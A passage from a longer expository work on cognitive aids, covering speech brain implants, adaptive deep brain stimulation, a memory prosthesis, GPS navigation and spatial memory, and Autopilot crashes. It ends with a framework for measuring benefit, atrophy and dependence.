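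The speech implants that have made the most progress only record brain activity. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, notes that they don't stimulate the brain to give the user feedback. The user learns what the implant has decoded the same way everyone else does, by reading the screen or hearing the voice.

### From electrode to cursor

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the most heavily used speech implant so far. The implant's user, known as T15, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. Wires run through his skin to a cart of computers.

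Each electrode picks up voltage from the neurons nearest to it. Every 10 to 20 milliseconds, the software reduces this signal to two features and passes them to the decoder. The first is the number of times the voltage crosses a threshold, which roughly matches the number of "spikes", or electrical pulses, that the neurons fire. The second is the signal's power in the frequency range where spikes occur.

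The simplest decoder for a cursor is linear:

v = W(r − b)

Here v is the cursor's velocity, r is the list of current firing rates, b is the list of rates when the person is at rest, and W is a table of weights. With only two neurons, the decoder might be:

horizontal speed = 8(r₁ − 20) − 4(r₂ − 30)

vertical speed = 2(r₁ − 20) + 6(r₂ − 30)

If the two neurons fire at their resting rates of 20 and 30 spikes per second, the cursor stays still. If they fire at 30 and 35, it moves right at 60 pixels per second and up at 50. Neither neuron represents a direction on its own. A real decoder combines hundreds of signals this way, so a single noisy electrode has little effect.

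The software sets the weights during calibration. The person tries to move the cursor to a series of targets, and the software assumes that they always intend to move straight to the target. It then chooses the weights that bring the decoded velocities closest to the intended ones. T15 at first imagined moving a computer mouse with his right hand. He later stopped thinking about his hand and relied on what he called intuition.

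After almost two years, the researchers replaced T15's linear decoder with a neural network trained on up to 44 earlier sessions. The average time he needed to gain control of the cursor each day fell from 2.0 minutes to 0.8, and his total daily calibration time fell from 17 minutes to 9.

An eye tracker, which needs no surgery, sometimes worked better than the implant. Card and colleagues compared the two in bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. On a grid of small targets, T15 scored 2.9 with the implant and 0.8 with the eye tracker. On larger targets, he scored 1.7 with the implant and 2.6 with the eye tracker. He used the eye tracker for most of the BCI's own menus and the neural cursor for his personal computer. Someone who can still move their eyes and needs only large buttons may therefore gain little from a cursor implant.

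### Why signals drift

A decoder that works well one day may work badly the next. The electrodes can shift slightly, tissue grows around them, and neurons change how they fire as the person tires or learns.

Suppose the resting rate of the first neuron in the example falls overnight from 20 to 15. The decoder still subtracts 20, so when the person tries to keep the cursor in place, it slides left at 40 pixels per second and down at 10. Recalibration fixes this by replacing the 20 with 15. If the electrode has moved and now picks up a different neuron, the software also has to work out the weights again.

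T15's speech decoder recalibrates in the background. After he produces five or six sentences in a day, the software creates an adjustment for that day and continues training on a mix of new and older sentences. It keeps a new version only if that version does better on sentences left out of training. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same man, estimated from recorded data that the decoder could stay accurate for at least 20 days with no new training data.

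Simpler systems can go longer without recalibration. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual*, a participant with ALS used six spoken commands for three months with no recalibration and a median accuracy of 91%. His electrodes lay on the surface of the brain, but the result doesn't show that surface electrodes are more stable in general, because telling six commands apart is much easier than choosing among 125,000 words.

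Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first user, had a much more serious problem than ordinary drift. He is paralysed from a spinal cord injury and received the company's implant in January 2024. Its 1,024 electrodes are spread across 64 flexible threads. Neuralink acknowledged in its *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) that a number of threads had pulled out of his brain in the weeks after surgery. His daily best score fell from about 8 bits per second to about 2, and he lost control of the cursor. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that around 870 of the electrodes had stopped working. Arbaugh asked whether the company could remove, repair or replace the implant, but its medical team preferred to avoid another operation.

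Neuralink's engineers changed the software instead. They made the recording algorithm more sensitive to the combined activity of many neurons, improved how the software translated it into movement, and redesigned the interface. Arbaugh's best scores returned to about 8. These are the company's own figures for his daily peaks, so they do not show his typical performance. He had also had more practice by then. Even so, about 150 electrodes with better software seem to have matched what the full set achieved at first. That is encouraging, but a user with so few working electrodes would have less to fall back on if more failed.

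### From attempted speech to sentences

T15's system first estimates which sounds he is trying to make. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network gives a probability to each of 39 English phonemes, the basic sounds of the language, and to silence. A language model then finds likely sequences of words that fit those sounds. When he finishes, a larger language model rescores the best candidates and the system selects one. T15 can have the result read aloud by a synthetic voice that the researchers trained to sound as he did before his illness.

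Accuracy has risen quickly. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) reported a system that got 23.8% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. For T15, the error rate with the same vocabulary size was 2.5% in the 2024 report and 0.8% in the 2026 report. The 2023 participant was a different person with fewer electrodes in the speech area, so better software accounts for only part of the improvement.

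The language model is needed because many sounds are hard to tell apart. The 2024 report found that the decoder tended to confuse phonemes that people form in similar ways. A simplified rule for combining the two kinds of evidence is:

score(words) = log P(brain signals | words) + α log P(words)

The first term measures how well the words fit the brain signals. The second measures how likely the words are in ordinary English, and α sets its weight. Suppose a man tries to say "I need my pills". The signals fit "pills" better than "pillow" by three to two, but the language model gives "I need my pillow" five times the probability. With α at 1, the combined odds of "pills" against "pillow" are three to ten, so the system prints "pillow". With α at zero, it would print "pills", but it would make far more mistakes in other sentences.

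### Fluent words that the user did not intend

When the signal is poor, a decoder without a language model produces obvious nonsense, but a decoder with one can make mistakes that look like ordinary sentences. T15's transcripts include "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated only "mostly correct". A colleague reading this in an email would know that something was odd but not which words to doubt, and might miss an error in a more ordinary sentence.

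T15 can catch such errors because he reads well, thinks clearly and sees each word as the system decodes it. A user with failing eyesight would have much more trouble catching them. If T15 notices an error but lets it pass, it is a silent error only for his listener.

It would help if the system could flag the sentences it was least sure of, but Zhang and Liu (2026) found in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding* that context can make this harder. Their program used magnetic recordings, taken from outside the head, to pick out which segment of speech a person had heard. Adding information from the preceding segments raised accuracy from 44% to 59% in the English-speech test, one of two they ran. When the right segment had started far down the program's list, adding context seldom corrected the error, and did so even less often when the program was confident,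 as measured by the gap between its top two scores. Of the cases where the right segment started between 21st and 50th, context corrected 1.4% in the least confident quarter and 0.5% in the most confident.

This happens because context can push one wrong answer well ahead of another wrong answer. A right answer that starts far behind uses most of its advantage from context to catch up, so it rarely wins by much. The problem may be smaller for implants, which record much stronger signals than sensors outside the head, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that adds a context score to a neural score. Zhang and Liu suggest keeping the two scores separate, which let their program answer 75% of the time instead of 57% at the same reliability.

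Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, warn that decoding whole words or meanings, rather than sounds or movements, may let the language model outweigh the evidence from the brain. Another review, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), relays recommendations that users should have explicit ways to start and stop the system and to confirm or veto its output.

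T15's system has most of these controls. He can correct a sentence, rate it, and choose whether to have it spoken. The researchers train the system on sentences he has marked as correct. If he marked a fluent mistake as correct to save time, the decoder would learn to associate his brain activity with words he had not tried to say. He told the researchers that he pressed the wrong rating button on fewer than 1% of sentences, but they had no independent way to check.

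### Years of use at home

T15 had used the system for more than 3,800 hours by 22 months after surgery. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that this includes time when it was on but idle. For the first nine months, a researcher had to be there to connect him. Once his carers were allowed to connect him, he used it on 364 of the next 397 days. Setting up takes them about 20 minutes, and he can then use it for up to 19 hours without their help. He has kept a full-time job.

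With the implant, he produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. When he enrolled, he managed about six words a minute with a head-operated mouse, and about seven when someone who knew his speech well interpreted for him. If the system stopped, he would lose roughly 50 words a minute, and probably more, since ALS gets worse over time. This dependence gap is very large, but there is no reason to think that using the implant caused any of it.

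The headline accuracy of 99.2% comes from a test in which he read out sentences from a screen. In everyday use, 53.3% of his sentences were entirely correct at first. He corrected another 12.9% himself and rated 26.1% mostly correct, a label he used when at least about two thirds of the words were right. Together, these make up the 92% in the paper's summary, and the remaining 8% were wrong.

Part of the gap between 99% and 53% comes from counting sentences instead of words. His sentences averaged about 11 words, and if each word has a 99.2% chance of being right, an 11-word sentence has about a 92% chance of being perfect. He also came to prefer mouthing words silently, which he found less tiring. In the reading test, silent speech was 96.5% accurate, which would make about 68% of such sentences perfect. The actual figure was still lower, so conversation must have been harder to decode than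 reading aloud. Accuracy in conversation, before corrections, is therefore an important measure of a speech implant.

The longest record of home use is for a much simpler implant. Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, followed a woman who received the implant in October 2015, when ALS had left her almost completely paralysed. She could select letters or call a carer with a "click", which she made by trying to move her right hand. She first used the implant mainly outdoors, where her eye tracker worked badly. She used it more as her eye movements failed, and at one stage she had it on for 20 to 24 hours a day. For over three years it was the only way she could get anyone's attention.

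Surgeons replaced the transmitter in her chest in 2020 because the researchers expected replacements to become unavailable soon. About a year later, her clicks began to lose accuracy. The small movements at the corner of her mouth that she used to answer carers' questions also became hard to read. The carers could no longer tell whether a call was deliberate. She stopped using the implant at night in October 2022 and altogether in March 2023.

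The electronics were probably not at fault, because brushing her hand still produced a clear signal at the same electrodes, while her attempts to move it no longer did. Scans eight years apart showed that she had lost a great deal of brain tissue. Vansteensel and colleagues think that the disease eventually made the implant ineffective, though they cannot rule out other causes. Recalibration can adjust for changes in a signal only while the brain still produces it.

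Wires that pass through the skin carry a risk of infection. An interim safety analysis of BrainGate, the trial in which T15 takes part, covered 14 earlier participants and 12,203 days with implants. Rubin and colleagues (2023) counted 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. The most common was irritated skin around the connector. Nobody had an infection inside the skull, and no safety problem forced surgeons to remove an implant. This is reassuring, but with only 14 participants, the true risk of an infection inside the skull could still be as high as about one in five.

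### Stimulation that adjusts itself

In many people with Parkinson's disease, the deep brain areas that implants stimulate show strong rhythmic activity at 13 to 30 cycles per second, known as the beta band. This activity tends to rise when medication wears off and movement becomes slow and stiff, and it falls again when medication or stimulation takes effect. Adaptive deep brain stimulation adjusts its current according to the strength of this rhythm.

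Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, set out the two rules used by Medtronic's device:

- Single threshold: when beta activity is above the threshold, the current goes to its upper limit; when it is below, the current goes to its lower limit. The change takes a quarter of a second.
- Dual threshold: when beta activity is above the upper threshold, the current rises gradually; when it is below the lower threshold, the current falls gradually; in between, the current stays where it is. The current takes two and a half minutes to rise and five to fall.

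If beta activity stays high for 30 seconds, the single-threshold rule delivers the full current almost at once, while the dual-threshold rule raises the current by only about a fifth of its range in that time. The fast rule is meant to end bursts of beta activity early, and the slow one to follow the rise and fall of medication over the day. A clinician sets the thresholds and limits for each patient. The lower limit is above zero because symptoms sometimes returned in an earlier study where the current could fall to zero.

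Neither rule involves machine learning, and both work much like a thermostat. Whether such an implant counts as an AI extender depends on how broadly one defines AI. But it regularly compensates for a lost ability, adjusts itself to one person, and acts without requesting their approval, so the same worries about reliability apply.

The main trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. Some dropped out because the device could not find a usable signal. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports results for 40 people on the dual-threshold rule and 35 on the single-threshold rule. Those who tolerated both spent 30 days on each without knowing which was which. The main measure was "on-time", the hours a day when symptoms were under control without troublesome involuntary movements. On the dual-threshold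 rule, 91% of people met the trial's goal, compared with 79% on the single-threshold rule.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound because the goal was only to avoid losing much on-time (hours of good movement) compared with continuous stimulation. The researchers chose the cut-off for success after the fact, and a patient could lose almost two hours of on-time a day and still meet it.

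*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports that with the dual-threshold rule, 22 people had more on-time than before and 13 had less. With the single-threshold rule, 13 had more and 16 had less. The average gain was about 1.4 hours a day, mostly from the dual-threshold rule, but it varied widely and quality of life did not change. Participants knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, which may have affected how they recorded their symptoms in their diaries.

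Even so, 44 of the 45 people who entered the long-term phase stayed on adaptive stimulation. They were nearly as likely to choose a setting that gave them less on-time as one that gave them more. Perhaps they valued steadier days or fewer side effects, which hours of on-time don't measure. Medtronic's summary of the trial lists 17 adverse events related to stimulation, in 13 of 45 people, none serious. The single-threshold rule used 15% less electrical energy than continuous stimulation. On this evidence, adaptive stimulation is a reasonable option for people whose symptoms still fluctuate, but not a clear improvement for everyone.

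Adaptive stimulation typically fails because of a false reading. Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that electrical signals from the heart or the patient's movements can leak into the beta band and make the device raise or lower the current unnecessarily. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, six of the eight patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, but the researchers had to deal with this kind of error during setup. People could ignore a wrong prompt from COACH, and T15 can delete a wrong word, but a patient whose stimulator misreads a heartbeat has no output to inspect. They may notice only that they feel stiffer or that their mood has changed, and attribute it to the disease.

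### A prosthesis for memory

An experimental memory prosthesis uses a more elaborate model. The device records from and stimulates the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming new memories. It was tested in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes there to help doctors find the source of their seizures.

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson and colleagues (2018) first recorded neurons while participants did a memory test. Each person saw an image, waited, and then had to pick it out from several others. The researchers fitted a model that used the firing of neurons in one area of the hippocampus, CA3, to predict the firing in the next, CA1, when the person remembered correctly. In later rounds, while the person was looking at the image, the researchers stimulated CA1 with the pattern the model predicted.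 Short-term memory improved by 37%, and memory for the images in a later test improved by 35%.

In a follow-up study, Roeder and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen memory for particular kinds of image by using a fixed pattern of stimulation for each kind. Performance changed significantly in 22% of the combinations of patient and image type, and improvements outnumbered declines by only about two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, performance changed significantly in 38% of combinations, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

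So the stimulation sometimes made memory worse. The tests all took place in hospital, with temporary electrodes and pictures on a screen. They show that patterned stimulation can affect whether a person remembers something, but nobody has yet shown that it would help someone like Helen remember a visitor. She would also have no way to tell which memories the device had weakened.

Another implant that records and stimulates, CorTec's Brain Interchange, aims to help people regain arm movement after a stroke. Surgeons in Seattle implanted it in a second person in February 2026, according to the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ (*Εμφύτευμα τσιπ στον εγκέφαλο*, 2026). Well-timed stimulation is meant to help the brain reorganise itself. If this leads to lasting improvement, patients might eventually manage without the device, which would make it closer to a treatment than to an extender.

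### The devices in 2026

In March 2026, China approved NEO, one of the simplest implants of this kind, for people with spinal cord injuries in the neck. *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026) describes it as the first invasive BCI for movement that any country has approved for routine use. Made by Neuracle Medical Technology in Shanghai, NEO has eight sensors that rest on the membrane around the brain. When the wearer tries to move their hand, the software drives an air-powered glove that helps them grip. Eight sensors are too few for the kind of speech decoding that T15 has, but opening and closing a glove requires far less information. Because the sensors do not enter the brain tissue, NEO also avoids some of the risks of implants that do.

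Neuralink has many more users than in 2024, but its implant is still experimental. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives company figures from January, when there were 21 participants. Several could control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, about as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse, and some could type up to 40 words a minute. Neuralink also reported no serious adverse events related to the device. By November it had more than 30 participants, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the large study that normally comes before an application for approval. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the company had not announced the trial's size or length.

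In November 2025, the FDA gave Paradromics, a Texas company, permission to run a trial of a fully implanted device to restore speech. The trial is due to last six years, which should show whether a speech implant without wires through the skin can last as well as T15's has.

Synchron, a competitor of Neuralink, paused enrollment in November 2026. Its Stentrode is a mesh tube that doctors pass through the jugular vein to a blood vessel next to the brain's movement area, without opening the skull. Ten people received the first version and used it to send messages, browse the internet and shop online. The second version is wireless and has fewer electrodes. Infobae, citing Wired, reports that it did not work as expected in its first users. Synchron traced the problem to the lead, the cable that carries signals from the mesh to the implanted electronics. It said that the pause was its own decision,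 that it had found no safety problem and that it would resume enrollment after improving the hardware. Neuralink could restore Arbaugh's cursor control with new software because some of his electrodes still delivered a usable signal, but a better decoder is of little use when the cable does not carry the signal properly.

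## What do smart navigators do to their users' safety and sense of direction?

Far more people rely on route guidance than on any implant, and most of them could find their way without it when they started using it. Route guidance is therefore a good case for studying how an extender affects healthy users over the years. It also has a long record of accidents.

### Mental maps and learned turns

People who find their own way use two kinds of memory, as Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) explain in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. One kind, which depends on the hippocampus, involves learning where landmarks lie in relation to each other and building a mental map. The other involves learning what to do at particular places, such as turning left at the bakery. It depends on the caudate nucleus, a part of the brain that also supports habits such as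 riding a bicycle. If one system is damaged, the other still works.

Either a learned series of turns or a mental map will get someone to work on a normal day. If roadworks close a street on the route, the driver needs the mental map to work out a way round. But following the learned turns takes very little attention, which is why people can drive home while thinking about something else.

Turn-by-turn guidance gives drivers little practice with either kind of memory. The app keeps track of where the driver is and where she is going, so she doesn't need a map in her head. Dahmani and Bohbot liken following its directions to using the second kind of memory, since both involve turning in response to a cue. But the cue is now a voice instead of the bakery, so she could drive the route forty times without connecting the turn to anything she would still see with the phone off.

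### What people learn on a guided journey

*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes one of the earliest experiments, which found that GPS guidance did not make people faster. Toru Ishikawa and colleagues asked 66 people to walk to six places in a city, along routes of 157 to 325 yards with three turns each. Twenty-two people used a mobile phone with GPS, 23 used a paper map, and 21 walked each route with a researcher before trying it alone.

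The GPS users stopped more often, walked further and went more slowly than the map users, and they drew poorer sketches of the routes afterwards. The people who had already walked the routes with a guide did best, but visitors to an unfamiliar city seldom have that advantage.

Ishikawa and colleagues thought that unfamiliarity with the technology might explain part of the result. The small screen also could not always show the walker and the destination together. Both problems are less serious with a modern phone. They also suggested that a constantly updating display makes people look down instead of around, which still seems plausible. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* reports that people whose device showed a route simply followed it, and recognised scenes from the walk less well than people who had a paper map with no route marked.

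In *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) studied brain activity during navigation. They gave 24 people a week to study the streets of Soho in London, then a two-hour tour. The next day, the participants lay in a scanner and watched ten films of journeys through the area. In five films, they chose the way to a destination at each junction and were right about 80% of the time. In the other five, the screen showed them which button to press.

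When participants found their own way, activity in the right rear part of the hippocampus rose and fell with the change in the number of connecting streets as they entered each new street. When a forced detour made them replan, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex rose with the number of options they had to search. Neither pattern appeared when they followed instructions.

In the experiment, the hippocampus stopped tracking the street layout when participants did not need it to, which is roughly what one would expect. This does not show that a satnav switches off part of the brain. The instructions came from a caption over a film, not from a satnav, and each film lasted about four and a half minutes. The study did not test whether years of guidance make the hippocampus worse at tracking street layouts.

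### Does the loss last?

Dahmani and Bohbot asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, how many hours they had used GPS in their lives, then tested them without it in two virtual mazes. In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform surrounded by mountains, trees and pyramids. Drivers saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and learned which path in each pair held an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would now choose the wrong path, while someone who knew where the object lay in relation to the pyramids could still find it.

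Drivers with more hours of GPS use did slightly worse on the first test with the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22). In the other maze, they drew poorer maps (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). These correlations mean GPS use accounts for only about 5% to 7% of the differences between drivers on these measures. GPS use had no significant link with how quickly they learned either maze.

Three years later, 13 of the drivers returned for retesting. Those who had used GPS more since then had declined more on the second test with the new pairs (correlation −0.68) and in map drawing (−0.52). These correlations are large but very imprecise, because they come from only 13 people. The confidence interval for the first runs from −0.91 to −0.10. On eight of the 11 measures, including the first test with the new pairs, the change was not significantly correlated with hours of GPS use.

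One objection is that poor navigators may use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot reply that drivers who rated their own sense of direction as poor had not spent more hours using GPS than other drivers. This is a weak check, because the ratings were a bad guide to ability, and a driver could have been a poor navigator from the start without knowing it. In the maze with the pyramids, people who thought they had a good sense of direction did worse once the pairs changed, and in the other maze the ratings did not predict performance.

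The follow-up is better evidence because it adjusts for each person's earlier score. But someone whose skills were already slipping might have turned to GPS for that reason. The study also had no group of drivers who never used GPS, so it could not measure atrophy in the sense of C − U.

Other research has the same difficulty. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) notes that people who depend on GPS tend to be more anxious about finding their way, less inclined to explore and worse at imagining a scene from another viewpoint. Any of these traits could as easily lead people to use GPS as result from using it. *Lost or lasting?* tested people's memory of a route two years after they had walked it once with a mobile map. Those who relied more on GPS remembered distances less well, but their reliance did not predict losses in the other kinds of spatial memory.

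The best summary of the field is *GPS Use and Navigation Ability*, a meta-analysis by Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024). They found 23 relevant studies and pooled 18 of them. People who used GPS more knew their surroundings less well and had a poorer opinion of their own sense of direction. However, Hedrih (2024), in *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*, notes that these associations were very weak and that there was no significant link with wayfinding, meaning how well people got from one place to another. Miola and colleagues think causation may run both ways, and they rated 69% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

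Some newer evidence suggests that practising navigation helps. Marquardt, Vockert and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal vascularization is associated with greater efficiency*, had 38 healthy people aged 62 to 84 spend three weeks finding places on a medical campus from a map on a phone. They got better at pointing towards places on the campus and at drawing a map, while 20 people who walked just as far without having to navigate did not improve. Since the pointing test used a virtual copy of the same campus, the training may have taught them the layout of that campus rather than a general skill.

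There is fairly good reason to believe that people learn less about a route when a device guides them along it, and much weaker reason to believe that guidance damages their general ability to navigate. The first effect may matter more to someone who drives in one city. If her phone dies after ten years of guided driving, she may not know the way home, even if she is still able to learn it.

### When the directions are wrong

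No official body counts accidents involving navigation devices, so Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) compiled a count from English-language news reports published since 2010. *Understanding “Death by GPS”* describes 158 incidents, in which a total of 52 people died.

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Crash involving one vehicle | 51 |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 |
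| Stranded or stuck | 31 |
| Long detour | 25 |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 |
| Trespass | 5 |

Single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of the crashes, compared with about 15% of all crashes in the United States. Drivers hit low bridges, or walls and guardrails on roads too narrow for their vehicles. The map usually showed the road in the right place but lacked an important detail about it. Among the incidents for which Lin and colleagues could identify a technological cause, missing or wrong details such as the road's surface, width or clearance height played a part in 53%. Roads that were missing from the map, or that were on the map but did not exist, played a part in only 4%.

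Bad directions led to only some of the 52 deaths. Distraction was involved in 21 of the fatal incidents, including one in which a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. Journalists are also more likely to report deaths and strange stories, and they leave out the journeys that navigators make safer because drivers don't have to read a paper map on the steering wheel. The reports therefore show how navigators contribute to accidents, but not whether they make driving more dangerous overall.

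In a later case, Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, on 30 September 2022 when his car went off a collapsed bridge into a creek (Schoenbaum, 2023). According to his family's lawsuit against Google, he was following Google Maps through an unfamiliar neighbourhood, and the bridge had collapsed nine years earlier. Another resident had reported the collapse through the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020. Google confirmed two months later that it was reviewing her suggestion, but the lawsuit claims that it took no further action. Google expressed sympathy and said that it was reviewing the lawsuit.

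Paxson may not have been careless. State troopers said there were no barriers or warning signs, and it was dark, so a driver without a navigator might also have gone over the edge. But that driver would have had less reason to take that road, and might have asked someone at the party for the way home.

### Why people stop looking

Navigation guidance is right so often that checking it rarely helps. A driver who has followed 3,000 instructions without being put in danger can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous. A rate of one in 1,000 would still be poor for something she consults many times a day, but after 3,000 good instructions in a row she will feel sure that the guidance is safe.

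The calculation also assumes that the next instruction will be like the last 3,000. Most of those probably came on busy roads near her home, where other users would soon report a mistake. People away from home depend most on the navigator and are least able to notice its mistakes. Of the incidents in which Lin and colleagues could tell whether the driver was local, 78% involved drivers from outside the area. One woman who drove into a swamp explained that she did not know the area, so she had assumed the road was fine.

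More accurate maps can make drivers less watchful, which reduces the safety benefit. If ten instructions in a million are dangerous and drivers miss 5% of them, one dangerous instruction in every two million gets through. If the makers cut the dangerous instructions to one in a million, but drivers now look up so rarely that they miss half of them, the rate is the same. These figures are invented, and in practice better maps may well make drivers safer overall, but safety depends on the driver's attention as well as the map's accuracy.

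A simple change to the display may not get people to pay attention to their surroundings. In *This is not the way*, Yüksel, Boogaart and Weisberg (2025) gave people in virtual reality a constant cue to direction, much like a compass, and found that it did not help them learn the layout. But aids designed to teach a mental map seem to improve navigation while preserving memory of the place, according to *Get the unbalance right*, a 2026 paper on handing mental work to tools.

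### When the alternative is staying at home

Most of these studies compare guidance with a healthy person finding the way alone. For some people the realistic comparison is with not going.

Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 895 drivers with an average age of 71 for *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*. The 82% who used GPS reported driving about 6,900 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for the others. GPS use was also associated with more driving among people who did badly on a test of orientation, the group most likely to give up driving. Drivers who used GPS more often had less confidence in their sense of direction, but did no worse on objective tests of orientation and memory.

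This does not prove that GPS helps older people keep driving, since people who drive long distances have more reason to use it. Still, it would be odd to advise a nervous 75-year-old to stop using GPS to protect her hippocampus if she would then stop visiting her friends.

Blind people have an even stronger case for using guidance. A long cane or a guide dog helps a blind walker avoid obstacles, but neither can tell her which street she has reached or which door belongs to the chemist. Sighted people get this information from signs. A phone that reads out the names of streets and shops may let her go somewhere new alone. Soundscape, an app that Microsoft has since discontinued, also played a sound that seemed to come from the direction of the destination, and left her to choose the route.

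A blind person who navigates by phone still needs her cane or dog. The phone's estimate of its position is often off by several metres, enough to put her on the wrong side of the road, and its map won't show scaffolding that went up this morning. If the phone fails halfway, she may find it much harder than a sighted walker to work out where she is. So it makes sense for her to learn the routes she uses every week by heart and keep the phone for the others.

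Early in its course, Alzheimer's disease damages the part of the brain that supports mental maps, and Marquardt and colleagues note that finding one's way is among the first abilities to suffer. Following a cue depends on a different system. Step-by-step directions may therefore suit someone like Helen because they require almost no use of the memory she is losing, which is also why they give a healthy driver little practice. Atrophy also matters less when the disease will probably destroy the skill anyway.

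Safety is a bigger worry. Helen may forget where she was going, misunderstand "turn left in 50 metres", or take the glasses off. If the glasses send her the wrong way, she is much less likely than Paxson to notice before she is in trouble. A guide for her would need to detect when she stops or strays and call someone who can talk to her, as COACH called a carer when its prompts failed. Good results from other users don't show whether such a guide would be safe enough for her. Morrissey and colleagues excluded anyone diagnosed with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and the CrossSense glasses work only in the home and garden.

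A fair trial for these groups would count how many journeys people make and how often they get lost or hurt. Testing how well they draw a map afterwards would miss most of the possible benefits.

### Driver assistance mistaken for autonomy

Some cars now steer as well as give directions. A system such as Tesla's Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues blame some crashes on people mistaking such an extender for an autonomous agent, and they think the term "auto-pilot" adds to the confusion. They attribute other crashes to the car failing to recognise a person or an object. US investigators have examined particular crashes, though Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do not.

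In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a road near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way, and the Tesla driver for inattention due to over-reliance on the automation. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The system was not designed to detect crossing traffic, and it did not detect the lorry. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat misunderstanding and faulty recognition as causes of different crashes, but this crash involved both, because the driver had stopped watching for a kind of hazard that the system could not detect.

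The crash that killed Walter Huang in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 fits their argument less well. Autopilot steered his car out of its lane and into a concrete barrier. The NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and, again, that he had relied too much on the system. Yet Huang had told his family that the car had veered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, so he knew that Autopilot could fail there. People can stop watching a system they know is fallible because it works most of the time.

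The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed a much larger number of cases, 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and closed its investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla had hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. NHTSA found a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and said that the name "Autopilot" suggests drivers are not in control. These findings strongly support Hernández-Orallo and colleagues on both points.

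A better name would probably have helped some of these drivers, but not Huang. A car can check whether its driver is watching the road, and NHTSA judged that Tesla's checks were too weak. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings through a software update. When NHTSA closed its first investigation, it opened another into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars with the update were still crashing.

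## Does regular use weaken what people can do unaided?

Suppose Helen scores 60 out of 100 on a test of household tasks just before she gets her glasses. Two years later she scores 80 with them on and 40 with them off, while people at the same stage of Alzheimer's disease who never had the glasses average 50. Then:

- benefit = 80 − 50 = 30
- atrophy = 50 − 40 = 10
- dependence gap = 80 − 40 = 40

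Illness caused half of Helen's fall from 60 to 40, since people who never wore the glasses also lost ten points to it. Comparing her only with her earlier self would wrongly attribute all 20 points to atrophy from the glasses. Most of the navigation studies had no comparison figure like the 50 scored by people who never wore the glasses, so they could not settle whether guidance damages people's general ability to find their way.

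### Studies that can isolate atrophy

Random assignment is the most reliable way to get that figure. Researchers give the extender to a randomly chosen half of a group, and later test everyone without it, at the same time and on the same tasks. Illness, ageing and familiarity with the test affect both halves alike, so the difference between their unaided scores is C − U. Because it would be hard to justify permanently withholding a useful aid from people with dementia, a trial could give half of them the glasses now and the rest a year later, and test everyone without glasses just before the second half get theirs.

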